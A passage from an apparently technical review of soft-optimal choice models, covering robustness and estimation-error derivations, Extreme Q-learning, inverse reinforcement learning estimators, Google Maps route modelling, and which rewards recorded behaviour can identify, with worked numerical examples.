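The last term is the entropy of the next state, so the agent gets a bonus for actions with unpredictable results. Computing it requires a model of the environment, unless the entropy is the same everywhere, which makes the term a constant. Eysenbach and Levine stress that training with an entropy bonus does not make a policy robust for the reward it was trained on. They leave open how their set of perturbed environments relates to the sets used in other work on robustness.

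Their simulations illustrate how randomness can help. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then placed an obstacle on the usual route. The deterministic policy almost always hit the obstacle, while the policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got past. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Both policies almost always succeeded when the displacement was small, but only the entropy-trained policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither worked beyond that. When they moved the puck during a trial, only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with big disturbances.

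A further test, on four simulated control tasks, adds less evidence than it appears to. The adversary changed the reward to r − log π, and only the entropy-trained policy did well. But that policy was trained to maximise the expected value of this reward, which equals the expected original reward plus entropy.

This derivation gives an engineer a reason to want a soft-optimal policy. It is much less convincing as an explanation of human choices, because people would have to fear an adversary with this particular budget constraint.

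### Errors in estimated values

Q-learning estimates action values from observed transitions, without knowing the probabilities P(s'|s,a). In large problems, the estimates come from a neural network and contain errors. The maximum over actions tends to select an action whose value is overestimated, so it is too high on average even if each estimate is right on average. If the errors have the same distribution as Rust's shocks, the expected maximum is again the log-sum-exp of the true values. Garg and colleagues use this to connect Q-learning to Rust's model.

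The mathematics is the same, but the noise is part of the payoffs in Rust's model and an estimation error in the learner's. In the earlier choice between actions worth 1 and 0, Rust's agent receives 1.313 on average. A learner whose estimates contain the same noise also expects 1.313 but receives only 0.731 on average. More training can shrink the learner's errors, but it doesn't shrink Rust's shocks, which are real reasons for acting, such as a sore knee or a full service bay.

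Garg and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect Gumbel errors. Q-learning takes maxima repeatedly, and the largest of many independent draws approaches a Gumbel distribution for a broad class of distributions. But each maximum may cover only a few actions, and the network's errors for different actions are not independent. Their analysis also shows that in a deterministic environment, each pass of the Bellman equation multiplies the scale of an existing Gumbel error by γ. Without new errors, the temperature falls towards zero and the recursion approaches the ordinary one. With random transitions, they expect a mixture of Gumbel and normal errors. In their simulations, the Gumbel distribution fitted the errors well for a running cheetah and a walker, but less well for a one-legged hopper.

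Their algorithm, Extreme Q-learning, does not depend on this explanation. It estimates log-sum-exp by regression. To summarise a sample of numbers x by a single number h, ordinary regression minimises the average squared error, and the best h is the mean. Garg and colleagues instead minimise the average of

exp((x − h)/σ) − (x − h)/σ − 1

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives E[exp((x − h)/σ)] = 1, and therefore

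h = σ log E[exp(x/σ)]

This holds for any distribution of x with a finite average exponential. If x is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, h is 0.93 for σ = 0.1, 0.62 for σ = 1 and 0.51 for σ = 10. So h lies between the mean and the maximum. The loss grows exponentially as h falls below the largest values of x, but only about linearly as h rises above them.

If the numbers are the estimated values of recorded actions in a state, h estimates the weighted log-sum-exp, with the policy that generated the data as the default. The algorithm never computes an entropy or evaluates an action that is missing from the data. Avoiding missing actions is useful in offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of records and cannot try an action to correct an inflated estimate.

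A separate regression then fits Q(s,a) to r + γV(s') with squared error, which averages the values of the next states. Using the exponential loss here too would repeat the error of the weighted-trajectory model, except in deterministic environments, where one regression is enough.

In 2023, Garg and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks with simulated robots. A score of 100 corresponds roughly to expert performance. The table shows their average score for each group of tasks, alongside the averages for two earlier methods.

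| Tasks | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | Extreme Q-learning, same settings within a group | Extreme Q-learning, tuned for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 77.6 | 77.0 | 80.6 | 83.7 |
| Ant mazes (6) | 50.6 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Kitchen (3) | 48.2 | 53.3 | 67.0 | 72.9 |

In the fairest comparison, which uses the same settings within each group, the only large gain is on the three kitchen tasks. Tuning for each task raised the scores further, but the earlier methods were not tuned this way. The gains were modest when the learner could collect new data.

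The exponential makes training unstable. Garg and colleagues limited the size of large errors and rescaled the loss, but about one run in six still failed on two of the online tasks, and they restarted those runs. Omura, Osa and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion*, show that the trouble arises when σ is small compared with the spread of the data. They replace the exponential with the first terms of its power series, so that the loss becomes

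Σ (x − h)^j/(j! σ^j), for j from 2 to n

with n even. For n = 2 this is squared error, and as n grows it approaches the original loss. When x exceeds h by 20σ, the slope of the original loss is about 485 million (in units of 1/σ). With n = 8 it is about 378,000, and with squared error it is 20.

Omura and colleagues compared the two versions on five online tasks without restarting failed runs. Their version did better on most tasks, particularly for small σ, where the original often failed to learn. It is more stable, but its h is no longer exactly the log-sum-exp. It lets a user move between normal and Gumbel error assumptions. Omura and colleagues also question the Gumbel explanation, since one network produces all the estimates and practical algorithms contain other components that change the errors.

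### The assumptions side by side

An observer inferring what people value needs a derivation in which the reward stays the same when the environment changes. Someone training a machine can choose a derivation for its convenience or guarantees. The table includes payoff shocks, maximum causal entropy and the corrected form of control as inference alongside the derivations above.

| Derivation | What is random | Who observes it | Meaning of σ | Assumption about transitions | Suitable use |
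|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff shocks | Part of each action's payoff | The agent, before it acts | Scale of the shocks | Shocks affect the next state only through the action | Inferring preferences and predicting responses to change |
| Maximum causal entropy | The action, in the observer's forecast | The observer, once the agent has acted | Unit in which the reward weights are measured | The observer knows the probabilities | Forecasting in the environment that supplied the data |
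| Cost of leaving a default policy | The action | Nobody in advance | Price per unit of relative entropy | The agent cannot change the probabilities | Modelling known habits; keeping a trained policy close to its data |
| Control of transitions | The next state | Nobody in advance | Price per unit of relative entropy, set to 1 | The agent can change any probability that is not zero | Fast planning; modelling movement with known passive dynamics |
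| Control as inference | The action, given success | Nobody; the modeller infers it | Converts rewards into log-probabilities of success | The modeller holds the probabilities fixed | Designing planning and learning algorithms |
| Costly attention | The state, and what the agent notices of it | The agent, to the extent that it pays | Price of information | The agent knows how likely each state is | Predicting choices when information is costly |
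| Robustness | The action | The adversary knows its probabilities but not its outcome | Strength of the changes that the policy guards against | Fixed when rewards change; otherwise within a set around the original | Training policies for uncertain conditions |
| Errors in estimated values | The error in each estimate | Nobody; the learner sees only the estimate | Scale of the errors, or a setting of the loss | The learner estimates their effects from samples | Training on recorded data |

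## Fitting a reward function with the soft recursion

The soft Bellman recursion turns a reward function into choice probabilities. To infer a reward from recorded choices, researchers usually guess the reward weights θ, solve the recursion, compare the resulting behaviour with the records, adjust the weights, and repeat. Most newer methods try to avoid solving the recursion again for every guess.

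### One gradient step

Each gradient step starts with a backward pass that solves the soft Bellman recursion for the current reward θ·f(s,a), giving the policy π (with σ = 1).

A forward pass then computes how often this policy would visit each state. Let D_t(s) be the probability of being in state s at step t. D_0 comes from the starting states in the records, and

D_{t+1}(s') = Σ D_t(s) π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

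where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. Multiplying D_t(s) π(a|s) by γ^t f(s,a), and adding up over states, actions and steps, gives the feature totals that the policy would produce.

Finally, each weight changes by a small multiple of the feature's observed total minus its expected total. This difference is the gradient of the likelihood that the dual problem maximises. Computing it doesn't require differentiating through the solver, because the derivatives of log-sum-exp are the choice probabilities. A small increase in a weight therefore raises the soft value of the starting state in proportion to the feature's expected total.

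Suppose a researcher knows every payment in the worker's problem except x, the pay in the old job. The only feature is 1 when the worker stays and 0 when the worker retrains. If a worker stays with probability p each period, the feature's expected discounted total is p/(1 − 0.9p). If the true value of x is 1, the average total in a large sample of workers is 0.689. The fit in the table starts from a guess of x = 0 and, at each step, adds to the guess the full difference between this observed total and the total the guess predicts.

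| Guess for x | Share who stay each period | Expected total | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.498 |
| 0.498 | 0.264 | 0.346 | 0.343 |
| 0.841 | 0.366 | 0.546 | 0.142 |
| 0.983 | 0.419 | 0.672 | 0.017 |

The next guess is 1.000. Each row required solving the recursion again, which is easy with one unknown value but slow with many. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, count the work as gradient steps times passes per solution times the number of states and actions. If moves are deterministic and there is no discounting, the random-utility model of Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues replaces those passes with one system of linear equations, which still changes with every guess.

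Rust's method for the bus engines, called the nested fixed-point algorithm, also solves the recursion again for every set of parameters. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that its gradient is also an observed total minus an expected total, using the derivatives of the reward in place of features. If the reward is linear, those derivatives are the features, so with known transition probabilities the two methods maximize the same likelihood. If the reward is a neural network, the formula still holds, but the likelihood may have several local maxima.

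The main derivation leaves out discounting. With discounting, the two likelihoods can give different estimates from a finite sample, because only the one from maximum causal entropy counts later choices less. With unlimited data from a soft-optimal demonstrator, the true reward weights maximise both.

### Estimating the policy first

In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the repeated solving. The records already show how often people take each action in each state, which economists call the conditional choice probabilities. With Gumbel shocks, these frequencies also reveal the expected shock of a chosen action, −σ log π(a|s). The value of a state is then an average over actions instead of a log-sum-exp:

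V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]

With π taken from the data, this is a system of linear equations in V. The system's matrix depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on θ, so the researcher inverts it only once. If the reward is linear in θ, so are the state and action values, and estimating θ becomes an ordinary logit regression.

In the worker's problem, suppose that 42.5% of workers stay each period. The equation for the old job is

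V = 0.425(x − log 0.425 + 0.9V) + 0.575(18 − log 0.575)

which gives V = 17.87 + 0.69x. The log odds of staying are x + 0.9V − 18, or 1.62x − 1.92. In the data they are log(0.425/0.575), or −0.30, so x is 1. A few lines of arithmetic replace the whole table of guesses.

The estimate of the policy is the weak point. Rust's sample has 60 engine replacements spread over 90 mileage states, so at least 30 states have none. Raw frequencies would imply that Zurcher never replaces an engine at those mileages. The researcher therefore has to smooth the frequencies across states, and errors in the smoothed frequencies carry over into the values.

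The soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus entropy, so a moderate error in estimating that policy changes the value only slightly. Suppose the worker's pay is known to be 1, but only 30% of workers in a small sample stay. The linear equation then gives V = 18.508 instead of 18.554. Putting 18.508 into the softmax gives a staying share of 41.5%, and repeating the calculation with that share gives 42.5%.

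The nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm, which Aguirregabiria and Mira published in 2002, applies this kind of correction while also estimating the reward. It starts with Hotz and Miller's estimate, computes the policy that the estimated reward implies, and then estimates the reward again, using this policy in place of the recorded frequencies. Sanghvi and colleagues report that it usually needs fewer than ten such rounds. If the first policy is close enough to the true one, the estimates converge to those of Rust's method.

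### Speed and accuracy

Sanghvi and colleagues put these methods into one class of optimisation problems. Each method maximises the likelihood of a softmax policy. Its action values are the expected return, including entropy, from taking an action now and then following some policy π̃. For maximum causal entropy and Rust's method, π̃ has to be the softmax policy itself, so both must solve the recursion. Hotz and Miller take π̃ from the data, and nested pseudo-likelihood uses the policy from the previous round.

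The methods were compared in three simulated environments on both the rewards and the policies they recovered. One environment, Obstacleworld, is a map with only three features, for paths, obstacles and the goal. With few demonstrations, solving the full recursion worked well there, and the two shortcut methods did poorly. The full recursion uses only the demonstrations' feature totals, and a few demonstrations are enough to show that someone avoids obstacles. The shortcuts also depend on what the demonstrator would do in places the demonstrations never reached. With more data, all the methods performed about equally well.

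In MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley, each of 10,000 states had its own feature, so nothing learned about one state applied to the others. All the methods did badly at first and reached similar accuracy at around 400 demonstrations. They also performed alike in Objectworld, a grid of coloured objects where the reward was a neural network. The shortcuts were much faster to train on average.

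| Environment | Full solution | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Hotz and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, 10,000 states | 4,196 s | 589 s | 194 s |
| Objectworld, 16 × 16 grid, 4 colours | 32 s | 4.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32 grid, 4 colours | 472 s | 30 s | 11 s |
| Objectworld, 64 × 64 grid, 4 colours | 10,699 s | 341 s | 104 s |

On the largest grid, fitting took three hours with the full solution and under two minutes with Hotz and Miller's method. Sharma and colleagues had earlier reported speed-ups of up to five times with no loss in reward quality.

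Sanghvi and colleagues recommend the shortcuts when data are plentiful, and the full solution when data are scarce but a few features describe many states. They also prefer the shortcuts when every method does badly, because they are faster, although more data would then help more than a faster algorithm. Memory also limits their version, which stores the expected number of visits from every state and action to every other state. For 10,000 states, that is 100 million numbers per action.

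### Two hundred million road segments

The Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe far exceeds that limit. Its road network has about 200 million states, and every destination creates a new decision problem. Barnes and colleagues point out in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) that a stored policy needs an entry for every combination of location and destination, while a reward function needs only one for each possible turn. Google can compute these rewards in advance and find the highest-reward route with a standard search. In a deterministic problem without discounting, this is also the most probable route under the soft-optimal policy.

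"Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps" fits the rewards by dividing the world into regions and shortening the backward pass. Its algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, starts from ordinary values, which a shortest-path search finds quickly, and applies the soft recursion H times. The modelled driver follows the resulting softmax policy for H steps, then takes the best route. With H = 1, this is Ramachandran and Amir's softmax over ordinary values. As H grows without limit, it becomes the soft-optimal policy.

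The headline result is a 16–24% improvement in route quality, measured as the relative gain in the share of trips on which the predicted route exactly matches the driven route. These percentages are consistent with a comparison against a hand-designed score that combines travel time with penalties. Exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for driving worldwide. For two-wheelers, they rose from 44.8% to 55.6% in selected cities, because worldwide data were unavailable. The average overlap between predicted and driven routes improved less, from 69.1% to 72.1% for driving worldwide.

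The gain over earlier IRL methods is much smaller. The table shows exact matches for driving in the selected cities.

| Method | Linear reward | Neural network plus sparse linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Softmax over ordinary values | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Full soft recursion | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding Horizon Inverse Planning | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Among the three methods with random choice, a richer reward function adds almost five percentage points, and the choice of algorithm adds less than half a point. The new algorithm therefore contributes mainly by making the richer function practical to fit.

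A model can also match more routes exactly while assigning worse probabilities. With a sparse linear reward alone, the new algorithm matched 49.3% of routes, compared with 45.5% for the plain linear reward, but its average log-loss rose from 3.9 to 26.7. That model often picks the right route but gives a tiny probability to some of the routes people take. People were also using the app's navigation during these trips, so some matches may reflect drivers following its directions.

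### Learning without transition probabilities

A road map shows where each turn leads, but in many other problems the researcher has only records of a state, an action and the next state, and would need to estimate the transition probabilities before using any of these methods. Kang and colleagues avoid that step by fitting the action values directly. The values must both reproduce the recorded choices and satisfy the soft Bellman recursion, so it seems natural to penalise the squared difference between its two sides.

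The difficulty is that the equation contains an average over next states, while each record contains a single one. Replacing the average with that single next state gives

E[(r + γV(s') − Q)²] = (r + γE[V(s')] − Q)² + γ² Var[V(s')]

where r and Q belong to the recorded state and action. The variance term is a bias that does not shrink with more data. Minimising the left-hand side favours values that vary little between possible next states, whether or not those values are right.

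For example, an unpaid training course leads with equal chance to job A, which pays 1, or job B, which pays 0, and either job ends the problem. Without discounting, the correct values are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for the course. Even with these values, the one-sample error for the course is always 0.5 or −0.5. Least squares reduces the total squared error by moving the jobs' values closer together, to 0.75 and 0.25, and no amount of data will correct them. This is called the double-sampling problem because an unbiased estimate of the square of the expected error would need two independent next states from the same state and action.

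Kang and colleagues remove the bias by training a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s') by ordinary regression. The mean squared error of ζ estimates the variance, so they subtract γ² times that error from the penalty. In the example, ζ for the course always equals the average of the two jobs' values. The subtraction cancels the spurious term, and the jobs' values return to 1 and 0.

GLADIUS alternates between improving ζ and Q. The penalty applies to an anchor action, whose reward the researcher must already know in every state. The other rewards then follow from r = Q − γζ. The objective isn't convex, but the algorithm provably converges to the best solution if the chosen function class contains the true action values and certain conditions on the gradients hold. Sufficiently wide neural networks satisfy those gradient conditions with high probability.

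They tested it on simulated bus engines, with 100 periods per bus, a maintenance cost that rises by 1 with each of 20 mileage steps, and a replacement cost of 5. The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated rewards. Rust's method had the advantage of being given the exact transition probabilities and the linear form of the costs. The state-grouping method, SAmQ, ran out of memory on the largest sample. Behavioural cloning fits the choices but does not use the Bellman equation.

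| Buses | Rust's method | GLADIUS | State grouping | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | – | 46.45 |

Surprisingly, a neural network beats a method that is given much more information. This is partly because the error is averaged over the states in the data, and with 1,000 buses, over 99% of the records of keeping an engine come from the five lowest mileages. At mileage 10, which never occurs in those records, the true reward is −10, while GLADIUS estimates −9.36 and Rust's method −10.12. A researcher who wants to predict what would happen if engines became expensive and managers kept them longer would do better with the linear model, provided that costs are linear.

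The advantage of GLADIUS is clearer in large problems. Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state, which gives about 10^130 possible states, far too many for an exact solution. With 1,000 buses, the error rose from 1.24% with two such variables to 11.35% with 100.

### Confidence intervals

An estimated reward is of limited use without a measure of its uncertainty. Rust's likelihood gives standard errors, but these assume that the cost function has the right form. A neural network relaxes this assumption, but usually without valid standard errors, because flexible methods smooth the data and the resulting bias can shrink more slowly than the sampling error.

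van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, construct valid intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the difference in value between two policies. They start from the fact that log π(a|s) is itself a reward function that explains the data. Its exponentials sum to 1 in every state, so the soft values are zero and the softmax returns π. They prove that using it in place of the true reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, if the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. To compare two policies, a researcher therefore needs to estimate only the demonstrator's policy and how states change.

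The next step is to correct the bias in those estimates. For each recorded transition, the correction measures how far the estimated values fail to satisfy their own Bellman equation. It weights these errors by how much more often the policy of interest would reach that state and action than the demonstrator did, then adds the weighted average to the original estimate. A similar term corrects for errors in the estimated policy. The remaining error depends on squares and products of estimation errors, which become negligible if each error shrinks fast enough. The estimates are also fitted on different trajectories from those used for the correction.

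In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in the value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014. Across two designs and three sample sizes, intervals with nominal 95% coverage contained the true value 90% to 97% of the time. They depend on the assumptions that choices follow the softmax, the discount factor is known and no action is too rare. They do not account for uncertainty about the shock distribution, which Christensen and Connault measure.

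van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed two classic datasets. One covers 731 episodes of illness among American workers in 1987. With a discount factor of 0.95, barring visits to a doctor in the first three days would reduce the expected discounted number of visits by 0.225 per episode, with an interval from 0.197 to 0.253. The other dataset, on contraceptive choices, is the one that Hotz and Miller used. Removing sterilisation as an option would change expected births by −0.004, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.011, because most couples would switch to temporary contraception.

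In both cases the estimated value of behaviour rises by about 0.4 when people lose an option. This value includes only the reward r, not the shocks, so the rise does not show that the restriction makes people better off. As in the earlier choice between actions worth 1 and 0, losing an option can raise the average reward but lower the agent's full expected payoff. If the shocks represent real reasons, such as symptoms the survey did not record, the restriction makes patients worse off even though their measured reward rises.

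## Which rewards soft-optimal behaviour can reveal

The confidence intervals of van der Laan and colleagues don't require the true reward, because log π(a|s) explains the recorded choices equally well. This is convenient for comparing policies in one environment, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what people value. Many different rewards would fit the choices even if an observer had unlimited data and knew the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and σ exactly. This is true even when the choices follow the soft-optimal model, with no other shock distribution or planning error behind them.

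### The full set of rewards that fit

The softmax formula says that σ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). For two actions a and b in the same state, V(s) cancels:

σ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

A soft-optimal policy reveals how much better one action is than another in the same state. It does not reveal V(s), or how much of the gap between two actions comes from immediate rewards and how much from later ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count the unknowns in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. Because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving one unknown per state.

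These unknowns are the soft values. Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

Cao and colleagues prove that any function v of the state can replace V here. If r is defined with v, then substituting v into the soft Bellman recursion gives the action values σ log π(a|s) + v(s). Their log-sum-exp is v(s), because the probabilities sum to 1, so v solves the recursion. The recursion has only one solution, and the softmax of these action values is π. Each v therefore gives exactly one reward that fits, and no other rewards fit.

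Take two such rewards, and let h be the soft values of the first minus those of the second. The second reward is then the first plus

γ Σ P(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s)

Adding γh(s') − h(s) to the reward is called reward shaping, and h is the potential. Along a trajectory, each γh(s') cancels the h subtracted one step later, so the expected discounted total changes by −h(s_0) under every policy, and the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002, for dynamic discrete choice, that this is essentially the only ambiguity in the reward.

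### A reward that fits perfectly and predicts badly

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward σ log π(a|s), which counts the whole appeal of an action as immediate reward, including the appeal of its later consequences. The table compares this reward with the true reward in the worker's problem, with σ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If retraining fails, the worker stays in the old job.

| | True reward | Log-policy reward |
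|---|---|---|
| Staying in the old job | 1 | −0.855 |
| Retraining | 0 | −0.554 |
| Each period in the new job | 2 | 0 |
| Soft value of the old job | 18.554 | 0 |
| Soft value of the new job | 20 | 0 |
| Predicted share who retrain, if it always succeeds | 57% | 57% |
| Predicted share, if it succeeds half the time | 53% | 57% |
| Predicted share, if it never succeeds | 27% | 57% |

The two rewards predict the same behaviour in the environment that supplied the data, but different behaviour once retraining becomes less reliable. The prediction in the last column doesn't change because, with the reward σ log π, soft values of zero solve the recursion for any transition probabilities and any discount factor. The log-policy reward therefore always predicts that people will behave as before.

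A machine trained on this reward can do worse than the people it learned from. If retraining never succeeds, the machine retrains in every period, because −0.554 is higher than −0.855. It then earns 0 per period instead of 1.

The shaping term contains the average γ Σ P(s'|s,a) h(s'), which uses the old transition probabilities, so the added amounts no longer cancel along a trajectory when those probabilities change. If the reward could also depend on the next state, adding γh(s') − h(s) would leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged in every environment. Cao and colleagues trace this result to work by Ng and others in 1999. They also connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when governments change policy, so a model that records only the old rules cannot predict the effect. Similarly, the log-policy reward has the form of a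 preference but records only the agent's old policy.

van der Laan and colleagues show that all rewards that fit the observed behaviour predict the same behaviour if someone removes an action or changes the temperature, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Their predictions also match for a pay rise of known size (in units of σ), because adding it to each reward leaves the differences between the rewards unchanged.

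Soft-optimal behaviour in a single environment does not reveal how much better off an agent is in one state than in another. Under the true reward, a worker in the new job is better off by 1.446 than one in the old job, while under the log-policy reward they are equally well off. No amount of data from this environment can settle which reward is right.

### Knowing one reward in every state

The standard remedy in econometrics is the kind of anchor action that GLADIUS relies on. The researcher must already know the reward of one action in every state, though not necessarily the same action each time. Writing a* for the anchor, the formula for the fitting rewards becomes

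V(s) = r(s,a*) − σ log π(a*|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a*) V(s')

V is the only unknown, and the equation has a single solution because γ is below 1. The remaining rewards then follow from V and the policy. In the worker example, suppose the researcher knows that the reward is 0 for retraining and 2 for the new job. The new job then has a value of 20 and the old job has a value of 0.554 + 18 = 18.554, so the reward for staying is −0.855 + 0.1 × 18.554 ≈ 1.

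Researchers often don't know the anchor's reward and set it to zero. Kang calls this assumption "a normalization, not a restriction". That is right about fit, because there is always a reward that has those zeros and fits the observed behaviour. But the zeros affect the model's predictions once the transitions change. If the researcher sets the rewards for both retraining and the new job to zero, the inferred reward for staying is −0.80. The model then predicts that 69% of workers would retrain if retraining never succeeded. The true figure is 27%, and the log-policy reward gives a closer prediction of 57%.

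van der Laan and colleagues extend the idea to a known average reward in each state, taken over the actions of some reference policy. They suggest that this average could come from separate data in which researchers do observe rewards. That would replace a convention with a measurement.

Sometimes a weaker assumption is enough. Kang's example of an anchor is engine replacement, with its cost given in advance. Rust estimated that cost, assuming it was the same at every mileage. The mileage after a replacement does not depend on the mileage before it, so any potential that varied with mileage would make the replacement cost vary too. Rust's assumption therefore rules out every potential except a constant. The assumption would be false if heavily worn engines sold for less as scrap.

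### Restricting the form of the reward

Rust's constant replacement cost is one example of a restriction on form. Machine learning researchers more often assume that the reward depends on the state alone. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this assumption to try to learn the potential along with the reward. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from those of a policy in training, and scores each move by

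g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The aim is for g to be the true reward and h to absorb the shaping. Kang shows that if training succeeds perfectly and transitions are deterministic, the score equals log π(a|s), which a researcher could have estimated from the recorded action frequencies. Splitting the score correctly into g and h requires a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected set of states and an exact optimum.

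If the restriction is false, the inferred reward is unique but wrong. The worker's true reward depends on the action. An observer who assumes it doesn't can still fit the 57% exactly, by inferring that the new job's reward is 0.89 higher per period than the old one's. If retraining never succeeded, the two actions would have equal value under this inferred reward, so the observer would predict that half of the workers retrain.

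### Watching the same people in two environments

A third remedy is to observe behaviour under the same rewards but with two different sets of transition probabilities or two different discount factors. Each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of its soft values, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. Cao and colleagues point out that, with n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for only 2n unknown soft values.

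In the worker's case, suppose the observer also has data from a town where retraining never succeeds and 26.9% of workers retrain. Both actions there lead back to the old job, so the log odds of staying, which are 1, equal the difference in immediate reward. Where retraining does succeed, the log odds of staying are −0.302. The difference of 1.302 must be the discounted advantage of the new job, so the new job is worth 1.302/0.9, or 1.446, more than the old one. By the formula for the fitting rewards, the new job's pay then exceeds the reward for retraining by 0.554 + 1.446 = 2. This recovers all three rewards up to a common constant, which doesn't affect behaviour in a problem that never ends.

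Some pairs of environments are too similar for the method to work. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of potentials. The method fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment can produce the same result as shaping it with another in the second. Even environments that satisfy the condition can be too similar for practical use. If retraining succeeded 99% of the time in the second town, the share of workers who retrain would be only about 0.05 percentage points lower than in the first, a difference that sampling error would obscure.

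The method also assumes that nothing else differs between the environments. If workers in the second town had the same rewards but shocks twice as large, about 38% of them would retrain. An observer who took σ to be 1 in both towns would infer that the new job pays 1.44 more than retraining, when the true difference is 2.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. Cao and colleagues consider a person who faces the same rewards in every period up to a known last date, and an observer who knows the value of each final state. Choices in the last period depend only on the immediate reward and these known values, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards. The observer can therefore use the change in behaviour as the date approaches to separate immediate rewards from later ones. This works only if the available actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits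 to the states. For example, if a problem strictly alternates between day and night, no behaviour can reveal a bonus for every day, because no action makes the next day come sooner.

### Choosing a reward by convention

Without an anchor, a restriction or a second environment, a researcher can still use a rule to choose one of the rewards that fit the behaviour. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state in the long run. They prove that this reward is unique and bound the error of an estimate made from a finite record of behaviour.

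The least-squares rule is a convention that selects one representative reward without removing the ambiguity. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons each period. One button leads to room A and the other to room B, and a period in room B gives 1 more reward than a period in room A. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent presses the button for B 71% of the time. The least-squares reward assigns 0.45 to being in room B and 0.50 to pressing its button. If someone swaps which room each button leads to and the agent knows it, the agent will still go to B 71% of the time, but the least-squares reward predicts 48%. More data would not fix this error, because it would bring the estimate closer to the same least-squares reward.

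### Scale, temperature and skill

None of these remedies determines σ when the rewards are known only relative to it. As in Rust's study of bus engine replacement, multiplying σ and every reward by the same positive number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so only a monetary amount known from another source can fix the unit.

If commuters in one city respond twice as strongly to travel time as those in another, they may care twice as much about time, or the unobserved reasons for their choices may vary half as much. An observer can still compare how each group trades time against fares, because the scale cancels in the ratio. The scale of the inferred reward doesn't affect a machine that maximises only that reward, but it matters once an engineer adds another term, such as a fuel bill in dollars.

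Recovering the reward is harder when demonstrators differ in skill. One common method gives each demonstrator a temperature in advance, based on a declared skill level, then fits a single shared reward by maximum likelihood. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that this method can leave a large error even when one demonstrator is nearly optimal.

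The proof uses a single choice between two actions. Suppose A is better than B, and rewards are scaled so that the gap between them is at most 1. A skilled demonstrator, assigned a temperature of 0.2, picks A 95% of the time. Several poor demonstrators, each assigned a temperature of 1, always pick B. With five poor demonstrators, the fitted reward is slightly higher for B than for A, and with twenty it is higher by the maximum of 1. The model allows for noise but not consistent error, because a soft-optimal demonstrator at any positive temperature picks the better action more than half the time. A demonstrator who always picks B therefore counts as evidence that B is better.

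Estimating the temperatures from the same data would not help in this example, because five people who always pick B and one who mostly picks A would look like five experts and one person guessing at random.

Kim and colleagues drop the choice model instead. They keep every reward under which each demonstrator loses no more than a declared amount compared with optimal behaviour. If the skilled demonstrator's declared limit is 0.05, B's reward can exceed A's by at most 0.053, however many people pick B. The poor demonstrators have a limit of 1, which rules out nothing. The improvement comes from the declared limits, which the method takes as given, and a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward. The method also leaves a set of rewards, and in this example the set still includes one under which A and B tie.

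### Private reasons, tastes and mistakes

Even an observer who knows r and σ does not know what the randomness is worth to the person choosing. It may reflect private shocks or a taste for randomness, and no record of choices can show which of the two it is. It may also be error, which benefits nobody. The table gives the worker's expected total in the old job under each interpretation, for three actions an assistant could take.

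| The assistant | Private shocks | Taste for randomness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the worker decide | 18.554 | 18.554 | 17.449 |
| Draws lots with the worker's usual odds | 17.449 | 18.554 | 17.449 |
| Always chooses retraining | 18 | 18 | 18 |

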